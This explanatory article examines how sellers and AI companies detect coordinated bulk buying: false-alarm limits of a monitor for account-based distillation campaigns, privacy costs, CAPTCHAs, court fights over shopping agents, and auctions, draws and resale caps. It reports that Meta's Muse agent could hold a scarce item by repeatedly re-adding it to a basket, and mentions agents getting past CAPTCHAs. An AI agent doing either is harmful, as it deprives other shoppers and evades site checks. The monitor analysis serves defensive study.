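Even the best possible monitor would make some of these errors, because some harmless groups behave exactly like coordinated ones. Khilar, whose monitor looks for groups of AI users with an unusual shared interest, worked out the implications.

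Suppose a harmless group of this kind appears in a share π of weeks. A monitor that uses only the accounts' behaviour cannot distinguish it from a real campaign, so it raises an alarm for either with the same probability, β. The monitor then raises a false alarm in at least πβ of the weeks without a campaign. If the company accepts false alarms in at most a share α of those weeks, πβ cannot exceed α, so β, the chance of catching a real campaign, is at most α/π.

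For example, a homework deadline might send hundreds of students to an AI model with the same problems. Suppose this happens in one week out of five and looks identical to a distillation campaign. A company that accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks could then catch the campaign at most 5% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.2). To catch it 90% of the time, the company would have to accept false alarms in at least 18% of weeks. This limit applies to every method of analysing the same behaviour, so the company would need other evidence to distinguish the students from the distillers, such as who pays for the accounts.

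Developers who test AI models on standard maths questions can also trigger Khilar's monitor, and using fewer accounts does not reliably prevent this. An early version flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, whether they used three accounts or ten, which was about as often as it flagged distillation. In the final test, the rate for three accounts ranged from 34% to 93%, depending on the version. The version with the 34% rate was also the most reliable at catching campaigns, so better detection doesn't always mean more false alarms for small teams.

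The monitor also raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign, twice the 1% rate that Khilar had set the thresholds to produce. Within 16 weeks, a quarter of the test runs without a campaign had at least one false alarm.

When an early version of the monitor detected a campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it listed were part of that campaign. However, the campaign's accounts were a large share of the total in those tests. If campaigns were rarer, innocent accounts would probably make up much more of the list, as in the ticket example. Khilar advises companies to treat an alarm as a reason for a person to investigate.

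### What a seller has to collect and keep

To link accounts, a seller has to store details that two of them might share, such as a card number, phone number, home address or browser fingerprint. It has to keep these details for as long as it wants to count purchases across accounts. Enforcing a limit for one concert takes a few months of records, but finding accounts that keep buying tickets to the same unrelated shows could take years of everybody's purchases. Almost all the records kept for this kind of monitoring are about people who have done nothing wrong. Ticket records show where people were on particular nights, and sometimes hint at their politics or religion. An AI company's records can be even more revealing, because people ask chatbots about their health, money and marriages.

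A seller can reduce the risk by hashing the card and phone numbers it stores. A hash function turns a number into a string of characters that is practically impossible to reverse, but the same number always gives the same string, so the seller can still find matches. Hashing protects phone numbers less than it seems to, because American ones have only ten digits, and someone who steals the list can hash all 10 billion possibilities and see which strings match. To prevent this, the seller also has to mix in a secret key and store it separately from the list.

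Identity documents link accounts more reliably, but do more damage if they leak. Ticketmaster plans to check Social Security numbers, which thieves can use to borrow money in someone else's name. Biometrics, or body measurements, are even harder to replace after a data breach. *Linking Souls to Humans* (2023) lists palms, irises and fingerprints among the features that could stop people from registering twice.

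Some researchers have proposed a way to count people without naming them. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a digital certificate showing that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. The holder can prove to a website that they have a valid certificate without revealing who they are. This relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. A ticket seller could use such credentials like this:

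1. The issuer checks each fan once, in person or with a document or body scan, and puts a credential on the fan's phone.
2. When the fan wants tickets, the phone combines a secret in the credential with the name of the concert to make a code. The same fan always gets the same code for that concert, but a different, unrelated code for any other.
3. The phone sends the seller the code, with a proof that it came from a valid credential.
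4. The seller adds up the tickets for each code and refuses further orders once the total reaches the limit.

The seller could then enforce its limit without comparing addresses or browser fingerprints, which would improve privacy. But the issuer still has to make sure nobody enrols twice. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a paper on designing these systems for the people who use them, describes one that relies on iris patterns. Sensitive data would move from many sellers to a few issuers. The issuers might protect it better, but they would also be more attractive to thieves.

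The accuracy of the count depends on the issuers. Each promises one credential per person, but someone who enrols with five issuers could buy five times the limit if the seller accepts them all. Most fans would also still pay with a card in their own name, so the seller would learn who they are anyway.

This kind of privacy also conflicts directly with the search for hired buyers, each of whom is a real person with a valid credential. If each customer had a different code for every concert, the seller couldn't use the codes to see that the same fifty people had bought tickets to five unrelated shows. It could ask for one permanent code per customer instead, but it would then be building a purchase history again, though without a name.

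### Time spent proving one is human

A seller can make the owner of a suspicious account pass another test instead of blocking the account, but these tests take up legitimate users' time. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) measured how long people spent on Google's reCAPTCHA on a University of California, Irvine page for opening accounts and resetting passwords. Over 13 months, 3,625 people used it without knowing that they were in a study. In about 80% of sessions they only had to click a checkbox, which took 1.85 seconds on average. In the rest they also had to pick out images, which brought the average total to 10.3 seconds. The researchers calculated these averages by assuming that the fastest 80% of times came from people who saw only the checkbox.

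One study of reCAPTCHA users estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on at least 512 billion sessions. That works out to about 5.8 seconds a session, but the users in the study averaged 3.5 seconds. At that speed, the total would be about 500 million hours. The number of sessions is also a guess, based on how many people used the service in 2010. The average time for all users may be higher than 3.5 seconds, though, because most of the participants were students, who are probably faster than the average internet user.

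Age does make a difference. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, paid 1,400 people to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. On average, each additional year of age added 0.09 seconds, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. They also compared people's results with those of bots in earlier research:

| Test | People's time | People's success rate | Bots' time | Bots' success rate |
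|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | Under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The figures for people are rough. For distorted text, for example, the researchers measured how often people agreed on an answer and counted a difference in capital letters as disagreement. Even so, bots had the higher success rate on every test and were faster on all but one. AI has become much better at interpreting images since then. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up. They were working for small payments, and fans trying to see a favourite band are presumably more patient. But a fan who spends 20 seconds on an image puzzle when a sale opens may lose a seat to someone who wasn't given a puzzle.

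The burden is heaviest for disabled people. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (Sajka, White and Cooper, 2021), a draft note for the web standards body W3C, points out that any test based on a task excludes people who cannot do it. Blind users can often ask for a recording of distorted speech instead, but users who are also deaf cannot use it, and even people with good hearing can find the recordings hard to understand.

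*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports a small experiment in which thirty people with ordinary sight passed 82.5% of their reCAPTCHA attempts, in about 13 seconds. Twenty people with poor sight passed 71% in about 15 seconds with their glasses on, and 48% in about 20 seconds without them. If each attempt were independent, people without their glasses would fail three times in a row 14% of the time, compared with 0.5% for people with ordinary sight. These results call for some caution because the researchers were promoting a rival test. But the experiment may well understate the problem for blind users, since glasses don't help them.

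WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* supports that reading. In the winter of 2023–24, the accessibility organisation surveyed 1,539 users of screen readers, which read web pages aloud. Respondents ranked CAPTCHAs as the most troublesome feature of the web "by a notable margin". The sample was not random, but CAPTCHAs had also ranked first in earlier surveys.

Aggregate monitoring could reduce this burden, because a seller that counts orders after a sale has less need to test everyone during it. In the example with a million accounts, a ten-second puzzle for every account would take users about 2,800 hours in total. If brokers held 0.2% of accounts, giving the puzzle only to the 11,780 flagged accounts would take 33 hours. Passing would be only weak evidence that an account is legitimate, since a broker's hired workers can solve puzzles too.

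Tests that run in the background are easier on users, but Sajka and colleagues warn that some of them collect data people would rather keep private. Even the quick reCAPTCHA checkbox uses tracking cookies and browsing history, according to *Dazed & Confused*. A seller that wants to save its customers time may therefore have to invade their privacy more.

### Customers who buy the way brokers do

Parents who use both their accounts to buy eight seats for a family reunion can look suspicious, especially if they share a card. An office manager who books seats for clients, or a fan who collects money from a dozen friends, may look even more suspicious. These people may well be exceeding the purchase limit, but they intend to use the seats.

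Counting tickets by household would be fair to other fans in the parents' case, but unfair to five unrelated tenants who share a house. With a household limit of six tickets, only three of them could go with a friend. The seller could let tenants explain their situation and let organisers book openly for a group, but brokers would then pose as either. Asking for attendees' names would make that harder, but the seller would have to collect more data.

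Shared IP addresses cause similar mistakes in households, offices and virtual private networks (VPNs). Many people use VPNs for privacy, and a VPN sends its customers' traffic through shared addresses. Google says this can trigger reCAPTCHA when the combined traffic looks automated, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. A seller would avoid most of the harm by treating a shared address as a reason to look for other evidence rather than as grounds for a block.

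### AI agents that shop for one person

An AI agent that shops for a single customer is a bot, but it might buy no more than the customer would have bought by hand. In PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search*, 45% of consumers said they were comfortable letting an agent complete a purchase. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents so far make only 0.4% of online purchases worldwide.

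Amazon has gone furthest in keeping out other companies' agents. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for users. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (NDTV Profit, *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*).

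An appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. It held that, under federal anti-hacking law, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" and not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint.

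Meta launched a shopping agent called Muse that same week, and Amazon blocked it on 20 September. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Meta argues more broadly that a business that refuses a personal agent refuses the customer behind it, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026). By early December, Amazon was considering a change of course, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*.

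The appeal ruling does not require shops to admit agents. It left open claims for breach of contract, and Amazon blocked Muse by citing terms its customers had accepted. Amazon also has motives unrelated to bulk buying. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and agents may ignore advertisements. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that personal agents harm other shoppers. Fans buying concert tickets face more legal risk, because a fan whose agent gets past a CAPTCHA might be breaking the BOTS Act.

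Some sites accidentally block agents they have permitted. Walmart has agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but its checks for human customers have interrupted Muse. The property site Zillow has acknowledged that its defences sometimes catch agents it permits, according to Engadget. Mistakes like these may also affect disabled people. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the summer of 2026, 40.6% of 1,780 screen-reader users said they used AI for guidance with online tasks. Blocking every AI helper would probably shut out some of the people who find CAPTCHAs hardest, although using AI for guidance is different from letting an agent buy.

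Linking accounts can also make many customers look like one buyer. Muse runs on a remote machine with its own browser. If 10,000 customers use it to buy one pair of sneakers each, the shop may receive 10,000 orders from similar browsers on one company's network, as it might from a single bulk buyer. The shop can avoid this mistake by counting purchases by customer. Muse shops through the customer's own account, so a limit of one pair can apply just as it would if the customer had ordered directly. Agents could also identify themselves through Web Bot Auth, a system the internet company Cloudflare built for this purpose. That would show the shop whose software placed the orders but not how many people were behind them, so the shop would still have to link accounts.

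Personal agents can nevertheless cause aggregate harm without a bulk buyer. In October, The Verge found that Muse could hold an item on The RealReal, a second-hand designer goods site, by repeatedly adding it to a customer's basket, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access*. One shopper who does this keeps one handbag from everyone else. Agents can also overload a site by checking it too often. If 600,000 fans told their agents to look for returned tickets once a minute, they would send 10,000 requests a second, enough to use the full capacity of the ticket site in the earlier example. Limiting how often each customer's agent may check or hold something would address both problems without banning agents.

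### Milder responses and appeals

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the seller does next. If it emails all 9,980 wrongly flagged fans to ask who their tickets are for, and each takes two minutes to answer, they lose about 333 hours in total. That is a nuisance, but much less serious than 9,980 cancelled orders. A seller can therefore ask questions on fairly weak evidence, as long as it requires strong evidence before cancelling an order.

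As a middle option, ticket sellers can freeze suspicious tickets so that nobody can transfer or resell them while staff investigate. A freeze hurts a broker much more than a fan who plans to attend, though it is awkward for a fan who has bought tickets for friends. Most customers of AI companies have no such grace period, because a block can immediately stop their software from working.

Milder responses can still harm legitimate users. Khilar simulated a test in which a company slows down a flagged group of accounts at random times to see whether their work moves to other accounts, which might indicate a coordinated campaign. The test caught every campaign that moved its work, but 82% to 98% of the time it also flagged a legitimate team that automatically switched to spare accounts. The slowdown itself would also affect every legitimate customer in a flagged group.

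Wrongly blocked customers can appeal, but many won't. Suppose 60% of the 9,980 fans appeal, along with all 1,800 brokers' accounts, and staff spend ten minutes on each case. That takes about 1,300 hours, or a week's work for 32 people. If staff accept 90% of the fans' appeals, about 5,400 fans get their orders back, and 4,600 still lose theirs. Brokers will also get some accounts reinstated, since they have more practice at appealing and more to gain.

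The seats also have to be still available when an appeal succeeds. RouteNote reports that in the Oasis case, Ticketmaster said the tour's promoters would review forms from people who believed a refund was a mistake. If a seller has resold the seats before an appeal succeeds, it can offer only a refund or whatever seats the organisers have kept back. Holding the seats until the appeal deadline would prevent this, but other fans would have to wait.

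Customers can defend themselves only if they know what the seller suspects. A fan has no obvious way to prove that they didn't use a bot. But a fan who learns that their card appears on three other accounts can explain that the accounts belong to their children. Disclosing this also shows brokers what to avoid, so a seller might name the shared detail without revealing how many matches trigger a block.

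Appeals alone are a poor measure of a monitor's mistakes, because some innocent people never appeal and some brokers win their appeals. A seller could get a better estimate by having staff investigate a random sample of all blocked accounts. If 85% of blocked accounts belonged to innocent people and staff judged each one correctly, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true figure.

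## Removing the profit from bulk buying instead of watching for it

Monitoring makes bulk buying harder but doesn't remove the reason for it. Brokers buy hundreds of tickets because the tickets first sell for less than other people will pay, and many economists regard that gap as the real problem. If a seller could close the gap, or stop brokers from profiting from it, it would have much less need to cancel suspicious orders or ask fans for identity documents.

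### The case against low prices

Suppose 1,000 seats cost $100 each and would resell for $200. Ignoring fees, whoever gets them gains $100,000, and would still come out ahead after spending almost that much to get them. Brokers spend money on accounts, proxies and staff, while fans wait for hours in online waiting rooms. Economists call this rent-seeking, because the effort goes into capturing wealth instead of creating it, and the number of seats stays the same. On this view, bots are only the current way of competing for the $100,000, and if a seller blocks them, brokers will pay for some other method.

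People competed for tickets long before the internet. Bhave and Budish (2017) write in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* that $2 tickets for Charles Dickens's New York readings in early 1868 sold out in half a day and were reportedly worth as much as $20. According to one report, someone paid a boy $30 in gold for his place in the queue.

Many economists also think resale does some good, because it moves tickets to the people who will pay most for them. In its poll *Ticket Resale*, the Kent Clark Center asked US economists whether laws that limit resale leave potential audiences worse off on average. Alan Auerbach strongly agreed that they do, while Joseph Altonji disagreed. Katherine Baicker agreed "in an aggregate way" but warned that the effects would differ from person to person.

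### What resale did at 56 concerts

In *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, Leslie and Sorensen (2010) tried to measure both the benefit and the waste of resale. GAO's figure for tickets resold at a loss comes from this study. They matched Ticketmaster's records of 1.03 million tickets to 56 large concerts in the summer of 2004 with resales on eBay and StubHub. Buyers resold about 5% of the tickets on those two sites, at an average of 41% above face value. Ordinary concertgoers rather than brokers made 46% of the resales.

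Leslie and Sorensen used a model to estimate what seats were worth to people and how hard people tried to get them, because the records don't show either. In the model, people first decide how much effort to put into being early, then buy or wait, and those who bought can later resell. The speed of sales provided evidence about effort. Concerts with the largest resale markups tended to sell a larger share of their seats on the first day, which suggests that people try harder when tickets are underpriced. After fitting the model to the data, the researchers could simulate the same concerts without resale.

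*Resale and Rent-Seeking* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2014) estimates that resale increased the value of the seats to the people in them by 5%, measured by what those people would have paid. Extra effort in the first sale and the costs of reselling cancelled about a third of this, leaving a gain of a little over 3%. The paper's 2010 draft put the cancelled share at more than half, so the result depends a good deal on the model used. The gain was small partly because the keenest buyers had already tried hardest in the first sale.

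Concertgoers did not receive this gain. When the draft simulated resale without transaction costs, total value rose by nearly 11%, but resellers gained more than the whole increase, leaving the people who attended worse off. The data are also old. Ticketmaster's chief executive estimated in 2011 that buyers resold 20% of its tickets, so both the benefit and the waste may now be larger.

### Selling the best seats by auction

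The most direct way to close the gap is to let buyers set the price. Ticketmaster began auctioning some concert tickets in 2003:

1. The seller ranked the best seats, usually row by row.
2. Over several days, fans bid a price per ticket, starting at about face value. They could raise a bid but not lower it.
3. When the auction closed, the highest bidder got the best seats, the next highest got the next best, and so on until the seats ran out.
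4. Each winner paid what they had bid.

Bhave and Budish studied the US concerts on every 2007 tour that used these auctions. The 22 tours included 576 concerts, with an average of about 97 auctioned seats per concert. The researchers matched 8,425 winning bids to eBay sales of tickets in the same section and row at the same concert. They also knew the fixed price Ticketmaster had charged for similar seats. Both prices below include fees.

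| | Auction | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first sale | $274 | $145 |
| Average profit from reselling on eBay, after eBay's fees | $6 | $136 |
| Share of the variation in resale prices that the first price explains | 66% | 24% |

The average profit of $6 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bidders who had won at least ten auctions, many of them presumably brokers, made about $19 a ticket, but that had to cover their time and risk. The auctions raised $16.9 million, compared with the $8.5 million that fixed prices would have raised.

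This is strong evidence that brokers' profit depends on the first price, since the profit almost vanished without anyone looking for brokers. But the evidence covers only the best seats, which tend to be the most underpriced. Brokers might make much less profit on back-row seats to begin with.

An auction also needs little monitoring. Someone with fifty accounts pays the going price for every ticket, so the extra accounts bring no discount. The seller must still make sure winners pay and nobody uses fake bids to push up the price. A purchase limit would matter mainly if one buyer tried to buy enough seats to control resale prices.

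Fans with less money still miss out when tickets are auctioned. The auction gave the broker's profit to the artist, and the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023) acknowledges that consumers are unlikely to feel the benefits. In the earlier example, the fan who valued a seat at $180 stays home whether the $240 goes to a broker or to the artist. Inexperienced bidders can also overpay. About 14% of winning bids for the best group of seats were at least 25% higher than they needed to be. The seller could prevent this by charging everyone in a row the same price.

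By the summer of 2017, Bhave and Budish could find no concert tour using Ticketmaster's auctions. They suspect that fans prefer the simplicity of a fixed price and find ticket auctions distasteful. Some sellers have gained part of the benefit of auctions by setting fixed prices more carefully. For example, all 30 Major League Baseball teams varied their prices by game, and on average the most expensive game cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. Bhave and Budish also suggest that Ticketmaster may earn more by sharing in brokers' profits than by eliminating them. This is consistent with the company's forecast that it would lose resale revenue if it enforced ticket limits.

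### When the low price is deliberate

An artist may deliberately set a low price so that poorer fans can come, and that isn't the mistake the economists take it for. What someone will pay for a seat depends on both how much they want to go and how much money they have. A student might give up a week's spending money for a $100 ticket, while a lawyer would pay $300 without thinking about it. If the ticket moves from the student to the lawyer, Leslie and Sorensen's measure records a gain of $200, even if the student wanted to go more.

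Bhave and Budish accept that artists may have reasons of this kind. Artists may also believe that cheap tickets will help them sell other things to the same fans later. But Bhave and Budish find it hard to believe that artists want brokers to collect the difference, so they think the real puzzle is why artists combine low prices with unrestricted resale.

That seems right, and brokers are only part of the problem. If the student can sell the ticket to the lawyer, the artist has in effect given the student $200 in cash. Many students would sell and be better off, but the artist would still be playing to lawyers. A low price fills the hall with poorer fans only if nobody, including those fans, can resell tickets at a profit.

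The Broadway musical *Hamilton* sold some of its best seats for more than $800, a price based on what resellers were getting, which left brokers little margin. It also offered 46 seats a night at $10 through a draw and prevented their resale, so they were no use to brokers.

### Why a draw still favours whoever has the most accounts

A seller that wants to keep its prices low can replace first come, first served with a draw, so that speed no longer matters. Nike did this in 2015 for its most sought-after sneakers. Gordon (2022) writes in *Fighting Scalping Bots May Be a Losing Battle for Retailers* that the change held bots off for a while, partly because the company had several minutes to remove suspicious entries. Resellers then adapted, and successful ones may now spend thousands of dollars a month on bots, proxies, ready-made accounts and card profiles.

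The arithmetic explains why they buy accounts. Say 10,000 fans enter a draw for 1,000 pairs, one pair per winner, and a reseller can make $100 on each pair:

| | Fans only | One reseller with 500 accounts | Many resellers with 40,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entries | 10,000 | 10,500 | 50,000 |
| Each fan's chance | 10% | 9.5% | 2% |
| Pairs resellers can expect | 0 | 48 | 800 |
| Expected profit per reseller account, before its cost | – | $9.52 | $2 |

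If the shop sold to whoever checked out first, and the reseller's software always won, each account would earn $100. The draw reduces that to $9.52, but 500 accounts are still worth 500 times as much as one.

Other resellers have a reason to join in as long as an entry costs them less than they expect it to earn. If an entry costs $2, they will keep adding accounts until there are 50,000 entries. By then they can expect $80,000 from 800 pairs, but they have spent all of that on accounts. The draw has made resellers compete on the number of accounts instead of speed, and doing so has used up their entire profit. If an entry cost resellers $10, not even the first extra account would be profitable.

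A draw must therefore link entries to people, as a purchase limit links purchases, to keep each person to one entry or at least make extra entries expensive. The US visa draw did this by counting workers instead of employers' registrations. A seller has more time for these checks than in an ordinary sale, because it can make them before announcing the winners.

A draw most inconveniences devoted fans, who can no longer improve their chances by turning up early, and customers whom the seller mistakes for bots. Gordon mentions people who come under suspicion because they have a new account or live in the same apartment complex as a suspected reseller. Nike just tells suspected bot users that they lost. This leaves resellers unsure whether they were detected, but customers excluded by mistake have no way of knowing that there is anything to appeal.

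### The black market in appointments

Resellers also sell appointments that public offices give out for free. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues began the work in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (2019) after the German Foreign Office asked for help. Applicants had paid up to $500 for an appointment at the consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai, even though the consulates checked identities.

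The sellers, whom the researchers call scalpers, got round the identity check by using software to book every appointment under false names as soon as it became available. When a customer paid, the scalper cancelled one of these bookings. When the slot reappeared online, the software immediately booked it again in the customer's real name.

Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting requests over a fixed period, such as a day, and allocating the slots by lottery in the evening. Each real person can enter once. If someone cancels, the slot goes into the next day's draw.

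Under these rules, scalpers no longer profit from entering false names because they can't transfer a slot from a false name to a customer. Suppose five people apply for four slots, and one of them is thinking of hiring a scalper. If the scalper enters that person's name, there are five entries and each has an 80% chance, which is the same chance the person would have had by entering directly for free. If the scalper also adds 95 false names, every entry's chance falls to 4%, including the customer's, and the scalper can't sell any slot that a false name wins.

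Both the draw and the identity check are necessary. Without the identity check, a scalper could enter a million false names, win practically every slot and sell them all. Without the draw, faster software would still win the slots, and customers would have to pay a scalper to book in their names.

A scalper could still flood the draw out of spite, or threaten to unless somebody paid. In the researchers' model, one applicant with a lot to lose might pay to prevent this, and the others would benefit without paying. But a scalper who sells only about one slot usually won't cover their costs.

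The researchers tested the idea on 240 people at a Berlin university, in groups of one scalper and five applicants. In each of 40 rounds there were four slots, and either three or all five applicants wanted one. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to an applicant, and participants were paid according to their points. The scalper could stay out or spend 150 points to enter the market, set a price and submit as many false names as the system allowed. Each group switched between the two booking systems every ten rounds. These are the results from the second time they played each version:

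| Booking system | Applicants for four slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit per round | Applicants' average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 points | 37 points |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20 points | 55 points |
| Daily draw | 5 | 20.5% | −23 points | 69 points |
| Daily draw | 3 | 7.5% | −10 points | 74 points |

The average profits include the scalpers who stayed out and earned nothing. The researchers adjusted the last column for the rounds with five applicants because only four could win.

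Every group played the versions in the same order, with the draw second. Scalpers came back when first come, first served returned halfway through and left again when the draw returned, which suggests that they hadn't simply lost interest over time. Some scalpers who entered under the draw tried to block it with ten or more applications, but this did not make applicants any more likely to buy from them in the next round.

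A laboratory scalper has no rivals and no real software, so the exact percentages mean little outside the experiment, but the reason false names fail does not depend on those details. Staff only need to compare the name on the booking with the applicant's passport, as a consulate does anyway, and don't have to search for linked accounts. The system mainly inconveniences people who need an appointment soon, since they have to wait until evening for a result and may lose several draws in a row. The office could give them extra entries for each day they have waited.

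Concerts usually lack the identity check, so a ticket won under a false name works as well as any other. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) reports the researchers' view that the system is unlikely to work where checking everyone's identity would be too burdensome, as at major concerts and sporting events.

### Tickets bound to a name

Some artists have required ticket holders to prove at the venue that they are the original buyers. Tickets to Miley Cyrus's 2007 tour cost at most $64 and sold out in about twelve minutes, and some were then offered for more than $2,000. Prices for her 2009 tour were also low, but buyers had to show the credit card they had used in order to get in. Bhave and Budish write that this eliminated resale.

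Binding tickets to names works against hired buyers as well as bots. Fifty people hired by a broker would all pass an identity check at the sale, but the broker's customers would fail one at the door because their names wouldn't match the tickets. But if only the person who booked has to show ID, a broker could still pay that person to bring in three customers on the same booking.

The organiser has to monitor the entrance instead of the website. Checking 19,000 people for ten seconds each takes about 53 staff hours, or an hour and a half for 35 staff. The organiser also has to control name changes. If a buyer can change the name online at any time, a broker can buy first and put in the customer's name later, much as the scalpers did at the consulates.

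This is hardest on people whose plans change, people buying presents and fans who would rather not tell a concert organiser who they are. It can also leave seats empty. Bhave and Budish cite the 2012 London Olympics, where corporate sponsors held many of the tickets but often couldn't attend, leaving large blocks of seats unused. Fans who paid for their own tickets would presumably turn up more often. Organisers can reduce the problem by refunding returned tickets and reselling them, as long as they resell them by draw or waiting list. If a returned ticket went straight back on sale, a broker's software could buy it again in a customer's name.

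### Caps on resale prices and the British bill

A government can instead let people resell tickets, but not at a profit. On 1 December 2026 the British government said it would bring a bill to Parliament within weeks. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* lists the main rules. Nobody could resell a ticket to a live event for more than its original price plus unavoidable fees. The law would also cap what resale sites charge and forbid people to resell more tickets than they were entitled to buy. Businesses that broke the rules could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

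*UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Resale Price Cap* (TicketNews, 2026) reports that ministers have dropped their September promise to publish a draft for two parliamentary committees to examine. The rules might take effect by the summer of 2027, according to Avopolis' *Νέα νομοθεσία στη Βρετανία βάζει τέλος στην αισχροκέρδεια με τα εισιτήρια συναυλιών*.

The cap would end bulk buying for profit if people obeyed it, however well brokers hid their accounts. A broker who had paid £127 for a ticket, including fees, could get back at most £127 and would lose whatever the staff and software had cost. However, Leslie and Sorensen noted in 2010 that Arkansas, Kentucky and Michigan banned resale above face value, but that the authorities seemed rarely to enforce such laws.

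The British plan gives most of this work to resale sites, which would have to monitor prices. They would not have to enforce the limit on how many tickets one person resells, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ticket Touting To Be Banned Sooner Than Expected* (2026). That gap hardly matters while the price cap holds, because reselling more tickets brings no profit, but it would matter if sellers found a way to take extra money privately. Someone entitled to four tickets could list four on each of five sites without exceeding the limit on any one of them.

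Viagogo, a resale site that would lose much of its business under a price cap, argues that caps drive fans to unregulated sellers. It says fraud rates in Ireland and Australia, which have caps, are nearly four times Britain's, according to The Independent's *Crackdown on ticket resales for profit ‘puts fans first’*. Caps may not be the cause of that difference, and fraud by unregulated sellers is already common in Britain without a cap. City AM's *Ticket tout bill branded as ‘not enough’ as Labour confirms crackdown* reports that Britain loses £9.7 million a year to ticket fraud, and that Lloyds bank estimates over 90% of reported scams involving Oasis tickets began on Meta's platforms. If those losses quadrupled, the extra £29 million would be about a quarter of the £112 million a year that the government expects fans to save. Both figures are uncertain, because many victims never report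 fraud and the savings are a forecast.

A cap also inconveniences fans who decide late and would pay more for a certain seat. Tickets resold at face value will be as scarce as they were in the first sale, so buyers will have to race for them again, and a fan with a bot will still have an advantage.

Ticketmaster supports the bill. It has capped prices on its own British resale site since 2018, and the law would make its rivals do much the same, as TicketNews explains in *Ticketmaster Applauds UK Resale Price Cap as Questions Remain Over Competition* (2026). Under the bill, the company could still vary prices with demand in the first sale. An artist could charge £60 for a seat knowing that brokers had little to gain, but could also charge £300 for it.
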